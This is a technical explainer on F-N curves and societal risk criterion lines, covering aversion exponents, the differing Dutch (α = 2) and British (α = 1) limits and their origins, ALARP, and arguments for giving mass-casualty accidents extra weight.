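# Extra weight for mass-casualty accidents in societal risk criteria, and why the criteria stop at about a thousand deaths

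## How F-N curves and criterion lines work

Regulators have to decide how much danger hazardous activities, such as chemical plants, dams and the transport of dangerous goods, may impose on other people. Many base part of that decision on a graph that plots the death toll of an accident against how often accidents at least that deadly happen, with a line marking the limit. On some of these lines, the permitted frequency falls faster than the death toll rises, so one accident killing 1,000 people counts for more than 1,000 accidents killing one person each. Some lines also end at a maximum death toll.

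The graph shows societal risk, the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills (Dutch sources call it group risk). Regulators treat it separately from individual risk, the yearly probability that an accident kills one particular person. They limit individual risk so that nobody carries a disproportionate share of the danger. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, illustrates the difference with a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of killing someone each year. A buyer may well accept that risk, since ordinary Dutch traffic is about four times as dangerous. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the faults cause one death in a century. With 10 million, they cause 100 deaths a year and probably a public outcry, although the risk from each car is the same.

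For a chemical plant, Dutch analysts calculate individual risk for an imaginary person who stands unprotected at the same spot all year. Planners can draw the results on a map as contours around the plant. The contours are the same whether they enclose a meadow or a housing estate. To show how many people one accident could kill, an analyst needs the F-N curve.

### Building an F-N curve

Engineers at a hypothetical chemical depot on the edge of a town have identified four accidents that could kill people and estimated the death toll and frequency of each.

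| Accident | Deaths | Frequency of this accident (per million years) | F: frequency of accidents at least this deadly (per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from a loading hose | 1 | 500 | 542 |
| Tank fire | 4 | 40 | 42 |
| Gas cloud, wind blowing away from the town | 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gas cloud, wind blowing towards the town | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column is a running total of the frequencies, added from the bottom row upwards. Accidents that kill 200 or more people happen 0.2 times in a million years. Accidents that kill 20 or more include those, so their frequency is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, and so on up to 542 for fatal accidents of any size. An F-N curve plots F against the death toll N. For the depot it is a descending staircase, flat between 21 and 200 deaths because any accident there that kills more than 20 people kills 200. Engineers use logarithmic scales on both axes because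 the frequencies that matter can differ by factors of thousands or millions.

Analysts can also build F-N curves from accident records. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, does this for British transport from 1967 to 2001. Records are little help with the right-hand end of the depot's curve. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), points out that there is usually little historical experience of rare accidents with severe consequences, which makes them more uncertain. The 0.2 in the bottom row would come from a model of tanks, valves and weather, and it is the least certain number in the table.

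Adding up the frequencies also prevents engineers from meeting a limit by splitting one accident into several. If a regulator limited each accident separately, they could divide the cloud drifting towards the town into ten clouds, one for each of ten wind speeds, each with a tenth of the frequency, and all ten might pass. On the cumulative curve, F at 200 deaths stays at 0.2 however finely they divide the scenario. Cox and Baybutt (1982), in *Limit Lines for Risk*, drew this distinction between a limit on the cumulative curve and the older Farmer line from nuclear engineering, which limits accidents one at a time. Cumulative charts are now the most common kind in dam safety, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, although the US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts, with a small f for frequencies that have not been added up.

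The table also gives a single figure for expected deaths, the average number per year, which engineers also call potential loss of life (PLL). Multiplying each death toll by its frequency and adding the products gives 500 + 160 + 36 + 40 = 736 deaths per million years, or about 0.0007 a year. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* notes that this number equals the area under the F-N curve, measured on ordinary axes because logarithmic ones distort areas. For the depot, F is 542 at N = 1, 42 at each of the next three values of N, 2.0 at each of the next 16 and 0.2 at each of the last 180, which also adds up to 736. The two sums agree because an accident that kills 20 people contributes to F at every N from 1 to 20, so it is counted 20 times in the area.

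In many technical fields, "risk" means this expected value, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. But expected deaths leave out the shape of the curve. A depot with only single-death accidents, at a rate of 736 per million years, would have the same expected deaths as this one, and so would a depot with only 200-death accidents, at a rate of 3.68 per million years. The main dispute about criterion lines is whether a regulator should treat those depots alike.

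### The criterion line

A criterion line is a limit that the F-N curve of an activity should not cross. Its usual form is

F = C / N^α

where F is now the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The constant C anchors the line: it is the acceptable frequency at N = 1. The aversion exponent α sets the steepness. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log F = log C − α log N, which is a straight line on the logarithmic graph. Ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer if α = 1, and a hundred times rarer if α = 2. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, reports that most lines in use have exponents between 1 and 2. A line can also have ends or cut-offs. A vertical boundary rules out accidents above a certain size however rare they are, and a horizontal one limits frequency whatever the size. The Dutch lines for major industrial hazards had neither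 when Jongejan wrote.

Two lines serve well for comparison: 10⁻³/N², which Dutch authorities apply to chemical installations, and 10⁻²/N, which follows from a British criterion.

| Deaths (N) | Limit on the line 10⁻³/N² | Limit on the line 10⁻²/N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years) | 10⁻³ a year (once in 1,000 years) | 100 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ a year (once in 10 million years) | 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 10,000 years) | 1,000 |
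| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ a year (once in a billion years) | 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years) | 10,000 |

The different anchors account for a factor of ten in every row. The exponent accounts for the remaining factor of N, which is nearly all of the gap at 1,000 deaths.

A regulator can anchor the line at a number of deaths other than one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 statement of British policy, gives a single point: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Someone then has to choose a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, used α = 1, which makes C equal to 50/5,000, or 10⁻². With α = 2 through the same point, C would be 0.5. Compared with the α = 1 line, the limit would be 20 times stricter at 1,000 deaths but 50 times more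 lenient at one death, where it would allow a fatal accident every two years. A steeper line is therefore stricter only above the number of deaths at which the two lines cross. The two lines in the table would cross at a tenth of a death, so the Dutch line is stricter from one death upwards.

The depot easily passes the British line, 10⁻²/N. It comes closest to the limit at one death, where its F is about a twentieth of the limit. On the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N², it passes at 1, 4 and 20 deaths but fails at 200, where the limit is 0.025 per million years and the depot's F is eight times that. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express the test as one number, the largest value of F × N^α / C on the curve. A system passes if this number is 1 or less. The depot scores 0.05 on the British line, where the largest value comes from its leaking hoses, and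 8 on the Dutch line, where it comes from its rarest accident.

Only the worst point affects the score. If the tank fire became ten times as frequent, the depot's expected deaths would almost triple, from 736 to 2,176 per million years, but its score on the Dutch line would still be 8.

Whether a criterion is met also depends on what counts as one activity. Jongejan discusses a Dutch line for the transport of hazardous materials, 10⁻²/N² for each kilometre of route. A 25-kilometre route passes if every kilometre just meets that line. A route of the same length with one kilometre at five times the limit and little risk on the other 24 fails, even though accidents of every size are less frequent along its whole length than along the first route.

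### What the exponent means

Rearranging the formula gives F × N^α = C, so this product is the same at every point on a line. On the line 10⁻²/N, for example, 10⁻³ × 10, 10⁻⁴ × 100 and 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 all equal 0.01. If a plant has only one possible accident, F × N is also its expected deaths a year. Three such plants on this line, whose accidents would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, therefore each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. Engineers call a line with α = 1 risk-neutral for this reason.

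Three such plants on the line 10⁻³/N² would have expected deaths of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ a year. The plant with the 1,000-death accident is allowed only a hundredth of the expected deaths of the plant with the 10-death accident. F × N² is the same for all three, so a regulator who regards them as equally acceptable is in effect measuring the badness of an accident by the square of its death toll.

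A rule that assigns a badness to each death toll is a disutility function. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj equates the exponent of the criterion line with the exponent α in the disutility function N^α. Each death in an accident that kills N people then counts N^(α−1) times as much as a death in an accident that kills one. If α = 2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 1,000 times as much, so the accident is as bad as a million deaths in separate accidents.

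This attitude is usually called risk aversion, but in economics that term means a dislike of uncertainty about the total outcome. Jongejan, following a 2005 analysis by Bedford, points out that α measures how strongly people object to large accidents and is not a coefficient of risk aversion in the economic sense. A better term is catastrophe aversion, which means preferring many small accidents to one large accident when expected deaths are equal.

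The equality of expected deaths at α = 1 holds only for activities with one possible accident, so an α = 1 line is "risk-neutral" only for them. Høj compares systems that all just meet the line 0.01/N. Those with a single possible accident have 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another system, whose F-N curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000, has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. This is the area under its curve, 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000).

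### Why a line needs an end

The factor of 7.5 depends on where the curve stops. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N_max, where N_max is the largest possible death toll, is close to the natural logarithm of N_max plus 0.58. It is 7.5 for a largest toll of 1,000, 9.8 for 10,000 and 14.4 for a million. Each further factor of ten adds about 2.3, so the sum has no upper bound. If the line 10⁻²/N never ends, a system can stay on it at every point and still have arbitrarily high expected deaths.

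The same thing happens at any exponent if one counts N^α in place of deaths. On a curve that follows the line exactly, the frequency of accidents with tolls close to N is αC/N^(α+1) per unit of N. Multiplying by the badness N^α leaves αC/N, and the integral of 1/N is a logarithm. Adding the accidents that pile up at the cap gives

expected value of N^α = C × (1 + α ln N_max)

which treats N as a continuous quantity and so comes out slightly higher than a sum over whole deaths. Put less formally, each tenfold step up in the death toll makes accidents 10^α times rarer and 10^α times worse. The two changes cancel, so the accidents between 100 and 1,000 deaths contribute as much to the total as those between 10 and 100, and so does every later step. With no end to the steps, the total is infinite.

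The expected deaths grow towards infinity slowly. On the α = 1 line 10⁻²/N, they would reach one a year only if the largest toll were about 10⁴³. The equal contributions matter at far smaller tolls, because a regulator who extends this line by a factor of ten in deaths allows another 0.023 expected deaths a year, whether the extension starts at 1,000 deaths or at a million.

If the line is steeper, with α = 2, a system on it has expected deaths of C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. On the line 10⁻³/N², expected deaths therefore stay below 0.0017 a year even if the line never ends, and stopping it at 1,000 deaths changes the figure by less than a thousandth. So if all deaths count equally, a line with α = 2 does not need an end, unlike one with α = 1. But if the badness of an accident is N², the expected badness on the steeper line is infinite, so that line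 needs an end too.

Figures in HSE's guidance illustrate the effect. HSE converts the upper British limit, which has a slope of −1, into a potential loss of life of 75,000, and a lower limit 100 times smaller into 520. These figures match the sums, expressed in deaths per million years, of 0.01/N from N = 1 to 1,000 and 0.0001/N from N = 1 to 100. The different end points would explain why the totals differ by a factor of 144 when the lines differ by a factor of 100. If both sums had run to 1,000, the lower total would have been about 750.

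### ALARP and the three regions

The British guidance has two limits because HSE sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are intolerable, and HSE will not normally permit them whatever the benefits of the activity. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In June 2025 HSE was moving this framework to new web pages but did not intend to change its principles.

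For individual risk, HSE puts the top of the tolerable region at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the bottom at 1 in a million for both. It adds that the upper limits rarely decide a case, because a hazard dangerous enough to reach them usually raises wider public concern first. On an F-N graph, the regions lie above, between and below two parallel lines. With the withdrawn guidance's spacing, the lines are 10⁻²/N and 10⁻⁴/N. The invented depot falls between them because of its hose leaks and tank fires.

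Under ALARP, the operator weighs the reduction in risk from a safety measure against the money, time and trouble it would take, and may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. ONR has no formula for "grossly". For high risks, it starts from a factor of ten between sacrifice and gain, a figure from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

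Suppose the depot's operator could eliminate the 200-death gas cloud for 25 years. That would prevent 40 expected deaths per million years, or 0.001 over the whole period. HSE's guidance values preventing one death at £1.65 million (a 2008 figure), so the benefit is £1,650, excluding avoided clean-up costs and other damage. Even with the factor of ten, the operator could refuse any measure that cost more than £16,500. Yet the gas cloud is the only reason the depot fails the Dutch line, and it would have to become eight times rarer for the depot to pass.

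## The Dutch, British and other lines: origins and present status

The Dutch line, which the depot fails, and the British line, which it passes, originated in the same period. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and a year later another killed 14 at Beek in the Netherlands. According to the history *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, the Dutch company DSM owned the Beek works and part of Flixborough, and both explosions did far more damage than experts had expected. British authorities commissioned a risk study of a large industrial area, and Dutch authorities followed their example. However, the Dutch chose an exponent of 2 for their line, while the British chose 1.

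### Nuclear beginnings

Engineers first used a sloping limit to judge reactors. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed plotting each possible reactor accident on a graph of its yearly probability against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. The limit was a line with a slope of about −1.5 over most of its length, so an accident that released ten times as much iodine had to be about 30 times rarer. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, credits Farmer with introducing a form of risk aversion together with the diagram.

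Farmer measured releases rather than deaths and set a limit for each accident separately. Ben Ale, a Delft professor who worked on the Dutch policy from its early years, recalls in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) that the Dutch chose a cumulative graph for chemical plants. A vessel can fail in infinitely many ways between a pinhole leak and a complete rupture, so a graph of separate accidents depended on how analysts grouped those failures. Ale writes that "governments do not like to be inventors" and regards Farmer's work as the precedent officials needed to adopt the F-N curve.

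In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed trial safety goals with a milder exponent of about 1.2. With that exponent, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts about four times as much as a death in an accident that kills one. The safety goals that the Commission published in 1986 give no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Under those goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either the risk of accidental death or the risk of cancer that people living nearby face from other causes.

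### How the Dutch arrived at the square

In 1979 the Dutch prime minister told parliament that the government would treat danger to people outside the factory fence as a separate policy area, "external safety". The most pressing case was liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which was about to become a common motor fuel. The year before, a tank car had exploded at a filling station without hurting anyone. Ale recounts in *Risk is of all Time* (2005) that the chief inspector for the environment did not wait for legislation and told inspectors to refuse permits for LPG stations with too many people nearby. The rule allowed no houses or offices within 25 metres of the tank or filling point. Between 25 and 50 metres it allowed two houses or offices for ten people, and the numbers rose in steps up to 150 metres.

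A government committee on LPG then considered whether the state could promise that no accident would ever harm the public. It concluded that the Netherlands did not have enough space for that, so someone had to specify a level of risk below which further reduction was neither desirable nor economical.

Meanwhile, the authority for Rijnmond, the industrial region around Rotterdam, had commissioned calculations for six hazardous installations. The potential for disaster was high, even compared with Dutch floods. Ale writes that industry did not want this widely known, and the societal risk results stayed secret for about five years.

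Officials based the national limit on the LPG rule. They combined it with the limit they had already chosen for individual risk, one in a million a year, and arrived at ten deaths at a frequency of one in 100,000 a year. Ale does not give the arithmetic. The individual limit came from the sea dikes, which the Dutch had designed after the 1953 flood so that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. The chance that a dike collapses was a tenth of that, and the chance that a given inhabitant drowns was a tenth again. The result of such reasoning depends heavily on its assumptions. In 1972 Buschmann, a consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, had started from the same dikes, assumed that a flood kills one inhabitant in a thousand, and arrived at one in ten million.

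Officials also had to choose an exponent α, which had to be greater than 1 for the limit to reflect what Ale calls the "apparent aversion against large disasters". Values in the literature of the time ranged from 1.2 to 2, and they chose the highest. Ale does not say who made the choice or why 2 was better than 1.2. In a later book, *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023), Ale deliberately names nobody, on the ground that the policy came out of many people's interaction.

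In the 2014 paper, Ale gives a theoretical reason for a steep line: as consequences grow, the probability must fall more than proportionately to keep the utility of the result the same. This assumes that an accident's badness grows faster than its death toll, which is the point in dispute. Even if that assumption is right, it supports every exponent above 1 equally well.

The choice of exponent within the published range made a large difference to the limit. The table gives the limit each exponent would have produced from the Dutch anchor of ten deaths.

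| Exponent (α) | Limit at 100 deaths | Limit at 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 1 million years | once in 10 million years |
| 1.2 | once in 1.6 million years | once in 25 million years |
| 1.5 | once in 3.2 million years | once in 100 million years |
| 2 | once in 10 million years | once in 1 billion years |

At 1,000 deaths, the limit with α = 2 is 40 times stricter than the limit with α = 1.2. The hypothetical depot would have passed with α = 1.2. Dutch authorities count only accidents with ten or more deaths, and at 200 deaths the α = 1.2 line allows 0.27 accidents per million years, more than the depot's 0.2.

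The paper *Premises for Risk Management* made the square national policy in the late 1980s. Officials also drew a line of negligible risk at 1 per cent of the limit. The limit for each kilometre of a transport route was ten times the limit for an installation. In 2000 a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded, killing 22 people and injuring about 900. The government responded with a decree on external safety that restated the criteria.

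The researchers who studied LPG for the government calculated individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths. The 2004 decree kept only the first two.

### Canvey Island and the British limit

The British limit started from a decision about Canvey Island, which lies in the Thames estuary close to large oil and gas installations. HSE published risk studies of the area in 1978 and 1981, and Parliament discussed them. Ministers concluded that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

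The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised on British safety policy, turned this verdict into a line when it studied the transport of dangerous goods by road, rail and sea. HSE described the method in the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The committee took an upper limit of one accident killing 500 people in 5,000 years from the second Canvey study. It drew a line through this point with a slope of −1, which gives 0.1/N, and made "no specific adjustment for aversion to high numbers of fatalities".

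The committee used the line for individual ports and for major road and rail routes, so that no community would face a higher societal risk than Canvey's. For the country as a whole, it multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the total tonnage handled in Britain. It called the result a national scrutiny level, above which the risks deserved special study. The members could not decide whether that level, or any other, was intolerable for the nation.

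In 2001 HSE set the limit used in the previous section, one accident with 50 deaths every 5,000 years. HSE traced this limit to Canvey as well and wrote that the committee had endorsed it. But the committee's line allows such an accident once in 500 years, ten times as often, and HSE did not explain the difference where it set out the new limit. The boundary for negligible risk stayed at 10⁻⁴/N. The committee had put its negligible line a thousand times below 0.1/N, and HSE's later guidance for inspectors put the equivalent boundary a hundred times below 10⁻²/N.

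HSE restricted the 2001 limit to major industrial installations and warned that it might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It referred readers elsewhere for ways to extend the limit to other death tolls. The slope of −1 in the guidance for inspectors was an assumption that HSE's risk policy unit had confirmed. Britain's α = 1 therefore comes from a committee that left out the extra weight, and the height of the line comes from what ministers had been willing to tolerate on the Thames.

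### An index with an exponent of 1.4

British inspectors also worked with a higher exponent. A full F-N curve takes time and skill, and few operators of chemical sites wanted to pay for one. HSE therefore developed a rough screening index, ARICOMAH, named after the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. An inspector needed little more than the death toll of the worst possible accident at the site and its frequency. The index estimated a "risk integral", which is the sum over all accidents of frequency × N^α, with α at about 1.4. At that value, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 15,800 accidents that each kill one person.

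The boundaries in the guidance fit this exponent of 1.4. HSE put the top of the tolerable region at a risk integral of about 500,000 and the bottom at 2,000. Weighting the accidents on the two British lines by N^1.4, with the upper line ending at 1,000 deaths and the lower one at 100, gives about 520,000 and 1,900 per million years. The inspectors' tool thus combined a line that gives large accidents no extra weight with an index that does.

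HSE then told inspectors to prefer expected deaths. The tools still calculated both numbers, but HSE wrote that recent research had questioned "explicit mathematic scale aversion", its term for extra weight that rises with the death toll. The change affected which sites would rank as the worst. A site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people reaches the upper boundary of the risk integral at 32 accidents per million years, but reaches the upper boundary for expected deaths, 75,000 deaths per million years, only at 75 accidents per million years. Expected deaths is the stricter measure for a site where accidents never kill more than one person. Such a site reaches the expected-deaths boundary at 75,000 accidents per million years, compared with 500,000 for the risk integral.

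Kevin O'Donnell of HSE described the research behind the change in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (2009). An internal literature review in 2008 found little evidence that society objects to multiple deaths as such. It found more evidence that people react to the type of accident, what it reveals about future dangers and whether a company or the government is to blame. In a 2009 report, consultants found some qualitative support for considering the size of an accident somewhere in the decision, but they reported that opinion was, on balance, against putting the extra weight into the numerical estimate of risk.

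O'Donnell also lists a practical drawback of exponents above 1, which is that they can lead to inconsistent decisions if someone presents a project in parts. Suppose a developer plans homes for 1,000 people near a plant where one accident could kill them all. With α = 1.4, the accident has a badness of 15,800. If the developer applies for ten blocks of 100 people and the planners assess each block separately, the ten scores add up to only 6,300, although the same people are in the same danger. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. The F-N curve avoids the problem only if the planners draw one curve for the whole estate.

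### How binding the lines were

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that the Dutch and British systems led to very similar land use and levels of risk, even though the Dutch line is 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. Ale called this result surprising and warned that even identical numbers need not mean the same thing in both countries, because their laws and histories differ.

One reason is probably that neither country enforced its line as a strict limit. The Dutch called theirs an orientation value. An authority could permit a plant or a housing estate that exceeded it, but had to justify the societal risk, as Gooijer, Wiersma and colleagues explain in *Groepsrisico op de kaart gezet* ("Societal risk put on the map", 2007).

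Britain was also lenient. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Operators could volunteer low-cost measures, and larger improvements could wait until the end of a plant's life. The guidance described the region above the upper societal boundary as "uncomfortably high", but used "intolerable" for individual risk. HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 2001 limit.

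British planning rules also allowed societal risk to grow unnoticed. When HSE advised on new housing near a plant, it considered the risk to an individual resident and the size of the new development, but not the number of people who already lived nearby. A town could therefore expand towards a plant one estate at a time without an objection to any of them. After a public consultation in 2007, HSE set up an advisory group of academics, officials and industry specialists to work on the problem. The group's initial briefing, HSE's *Societal Risk*, covers the technical issues to settle before regulators could consider societal risk explicitly in planning and site safety.

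HSE tested a new approach on seven sites. HSE would compare each site's F-N curve with guideline lines that gave no extra weight to large accidents. It would also map the surroundings in squares of 100 by 100 metres, coloured by the expected deaths per year in each. Red would mean more than 0.01 expected deaths a year and that further building was inadvisable. HSE planned to introduce the system in 2010 or 2011 if other government departments agreed. The 2001 document has remained in place longer than the guidance for inspectors.

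### From curves to maps

The Dutch moved towards maps as well. Two government advisory councils, on planning and transport, had complained that local administrators found the orientation value hard to use and that many people did not understand it. They also thought it unfair that a simple LPG station and a chemical complex with many installations had to meet the same value. Gooijer and colleagues, from two Dutch research institutes, responded with a map divided into 100-metre squares, each coloured by how its own F-N curve compared with the orientation value. The curve for each square covered the accidents whose effects would reach its centre and counted all the deaths they would cause, inside the square or not. On a second map they coloured the squares by expected deaths, much as HSE would do two years later.

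The researchers tried the maps on a railway through the city of Dordrecht and on Chemelot, a large chemical site. Some workshop participants objected to red for squares above the orientation value because it suggested a ban, and to green because it suggested safety. Others found the colours intuitive, and the researchers kept them. They concluded that people without training in risk analysis learn more from a map than from a curve, but recommended that the maps supplement the curve rather than replace it.

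Since the Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, Dutch law has no longer prescribed the F-N curve. Instead, it uses "attention areas" around hazardous activities, with separate kinds for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, where people indoors may not have enough protection if an accident happens. Their size depends on how far the effects of an accident reach, not on how many people live there. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, the same number at which the old line began. But the law sets no maximum for that chance, and it does not require accidents that kill 1,000 people to be any rarer than those that kill ten.

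Switzerland still uses lines with α = 2. They are in the federal criteria for judging risk studies under the Major Accidents Ordinance, which was introduced in 1991 after a 1986 fire at a chemical warehouse in Schweizerhalle, near Basel, and remains in force. The criteria include a zone between acceptable and unacceptable risk in which the authorities weigh the interests on both sides.

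## The case for weighting large accidents more heavily

Dutch officials left no record of why they chose an exponent of 2, but engineers and economists have offered several reasons for giving large accidents extra weight. Such accidents overwhelm rescuers, can destroy communities, and damage trust in institutions. A society absorbs many small losses more easily than one concentrated loss, and estimates for rare disasters are too unreliable to take at face value.

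Any of these reasons could justify extra weight without justifying an exponent. A constant exponent assumes that every tenfold increase in deaths, whether from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000, multiplies the weight of each death by the same factor, which is 10 if α = 2 and about 2.5 if α = 1.4. Bedford's 2005 analysis, which Jongejan sets out, avoids this assumption by giving accidents of each size their own weight. These weights follow N^α only if someone chooses that form. For rare accidents, the total badness is the sum of each frequency times its weight.

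### Rescue and the survival of communities

No region can afford enough rescue workers for its worst possible accident. Vrijling (2014), in *Multi layer safety*, calculates how many a region should have. A rescue worker costs about €100,000 a year, and Vrijling values a life at €1 million. An extra worker who would save one person per accident is therefore worth hiring only if accidents big enough to need that worker happen at least once every ten years. If the worker would save ten people, once a century is enough. Risk studies of chemical plants deal with accidents that happen once in a million years, so these will exceed the capacity of any rescue service of an economic size. A Dutch exercise suggested, for example, that the authorities would be very unlikely to get everyone out of Central Holland before a major storm surge.

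Rescue capacity, however, mostly affects the death toll itself. Suppose local hospitals can save 40 critically injured people. If an explosion critically injures 50, ten die. If it injures 500, 460 die, which is 46 times as many deaths from ten times as many injuries. If the death tolls have been estimated properly, the F-N curve already includes all 460 deaths, and giving them extra weight would count the shortage of hospital beds twice.

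Damage to the community is a better reason for extra weight, because the death toll doesn't measure it. Jongejan describes the number of deaths in the Dutch criterion as a proxy for social disruption and trauma. He cites *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) for the argument that larger accidents do increasing harm to a community's ability to function socially and economically. A town of 2,000 that loses 20 people in separate accidents over ten years still has its school, its shops and most of its families. If it loses 1,000 in one night, the survivors also lose the people who would have helped them recover.

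This supports a weight that rises faster than the death toll, at least over part of the range. But the weight would depend on the share of the community that dies. An accident with 1,000 deaths could destroy a village but leave a city of a million working normally. Vrijling makes a similar point about flood insurance, that a flood would be a national disaster in the Netherlands, whereas in a large country the flooded area might be a small part of the whole. The formula N^α gives the same death toll the same weight whatever the community's size. The weight also keeps rising after the community has stopped functioning, when further deaths can no longer destroy it.

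The number of deaths is also only a rough proxy for other harm. Jongejan found little correlation between deaths and injuries in industrial and transport accidents. The Swiss criteria partly avoid this problem by measuring injuries, polluted water and soil, and property damage separately.

### Trust and anxiety

Vrijling cites the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima as evidence that a disaster can destroy trust in a whole technical system. Vrijling calls this effect serious but hard to gauge. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), risk analyses often neglect indirect effects such as economic damage and lost jobs after a serious accident, although these can be the most important part of the risk.

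Jongejan uses characters from *The Simpsons* to explain why a regulator should count such effects. Mr Burns owns a power plant and Homer Simpson lives next to it. The two might agree on a level of safety that suits both, but the other residents of Springfield worry about Homer too, and the agreement leaves out what they would pay to make him safer. Similarly, an explosion at one LPG station would probably make people anxious all over the Netherlands. Their anxiety is a loss of welfare even if the explosion does them no physical harm.

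The loss need not grow in proportion to the square of the death toll, or to any other power of it. Suppose every accident that dominates the national news causes anxiety and lost trust equivalent in harm to 1,000 deaths, whether it kills 20 people or 200. That adds the equivalent of 50 deaths for each person killed in the smaller accident and five for each person killed in the larger one. The weight per death would jump once an accident was large enough to dominate the national news, then decline as the death toll rose further. Trust may also depend more on an accident's cause than on its size, as the evidence in HSE's 2008 literature review suggested.

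### Absorbing small and large losses

Momal objects that averages hide what is special about disasters. Suppose a falling one-gram grain of sand has a 10 per cent chance of landing on someone's head, and a falling one-kilogram stone has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, but only the stone's fall is worth preventing.

Insurance is a financial example of the same effect. An insurer can cover many small, independent losses because their total varies little from year to year, but a flood hits all the policyholders at once. Vrijling assumes that the premium for flood insurance is g times the expected damage, with g greater than 1, and shows that the optimal probability of a flood then falls by the same factor. Jongejan adds that where people cannot buy full insurance at a fair price, bearing a risk typically costs more than the expected loss. A regulator who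 considers only expected losses would then allow too much risk.

Economists usually represent this with a function in which each further loss is worse than the last. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738, reasoning that losing a ducat matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. On his function, losing a share x of one's wealth has a badness of −ln(1 − x). This exceeds x by 0.5 per cent for a loss of 1 per cent of wealth, by 5 per cent for a loss of 10 per cent, and by 39 per cent for a loss of 50 per cent.

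Suppose a community valued its inhabitants as Bernoulli valued money. For a village of 2,000, losing 1,000 people in one accident would be 39 per cent worse than a proportional count of deaths implies. For the Netherlands, with 17 million inhabitants, it would be about 0.003 per cent worse, and even a function that curved ten times as strongly would raise this only to about 0.03 per cent. At α = 2, each of the 1,000 deaths counts 1,000 times as much as a death in an accident that kills one person, whether in the village or the country. The difficulty of absorbing losses is therefore a good reason for extra weight when a loss is large compared with the group that bears it, but it justifies almost no extra weight for a country facing an accident at one chemical plant.

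### Unreliable estimates

Experts can also be wrong about how often disasters happen. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that for people outside a field, this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk, and that a rational decision-maker should allow for it because experts have made mistakes before.

An example shows why rare accidents need the larger allowance. Suppose analysts calculate that an accident with 1,000 deaths will happen once in a billion years, which is the Dutch limit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked a fault that would cause such an accident once in 100,000 years. The possible fault adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ a year to the average frequency, making it 11 times the calculated figure. If they had calculated a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the same possible fault would have raised it by only 0.1 per cent.

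The largest accidents permitted by any criterion line are also the rarest, so a steeper line provides some margin where estimates are worst, but it bases that margin on the number of deaths when it should depend on how rare the accident is. An accident that kills one person once in a billion years needs the same correction as one that kills 1,000 equally often, and the exponent gives it none. The analysts could instead correct the frequency on the F-N curve, from 1 to 11 per billion years, and leave the criterion line unchanged.

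*Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (Bedford, 2013) showed that the usual disutility function with a single exponent is "risk neutral, disaster averse, and insensitive to epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. The function multiplies N^α by the frequency, so only the average frequency matters. An accident known to happen once in a million years receives the same score as one that is equally likely to happen twice in a million years or never. Raising α worsens both scores equally. Bedford therefore proposed a function with one parameter for aversion to disasters and another for aversion to risk, which responds to uncertainty about frequencies.

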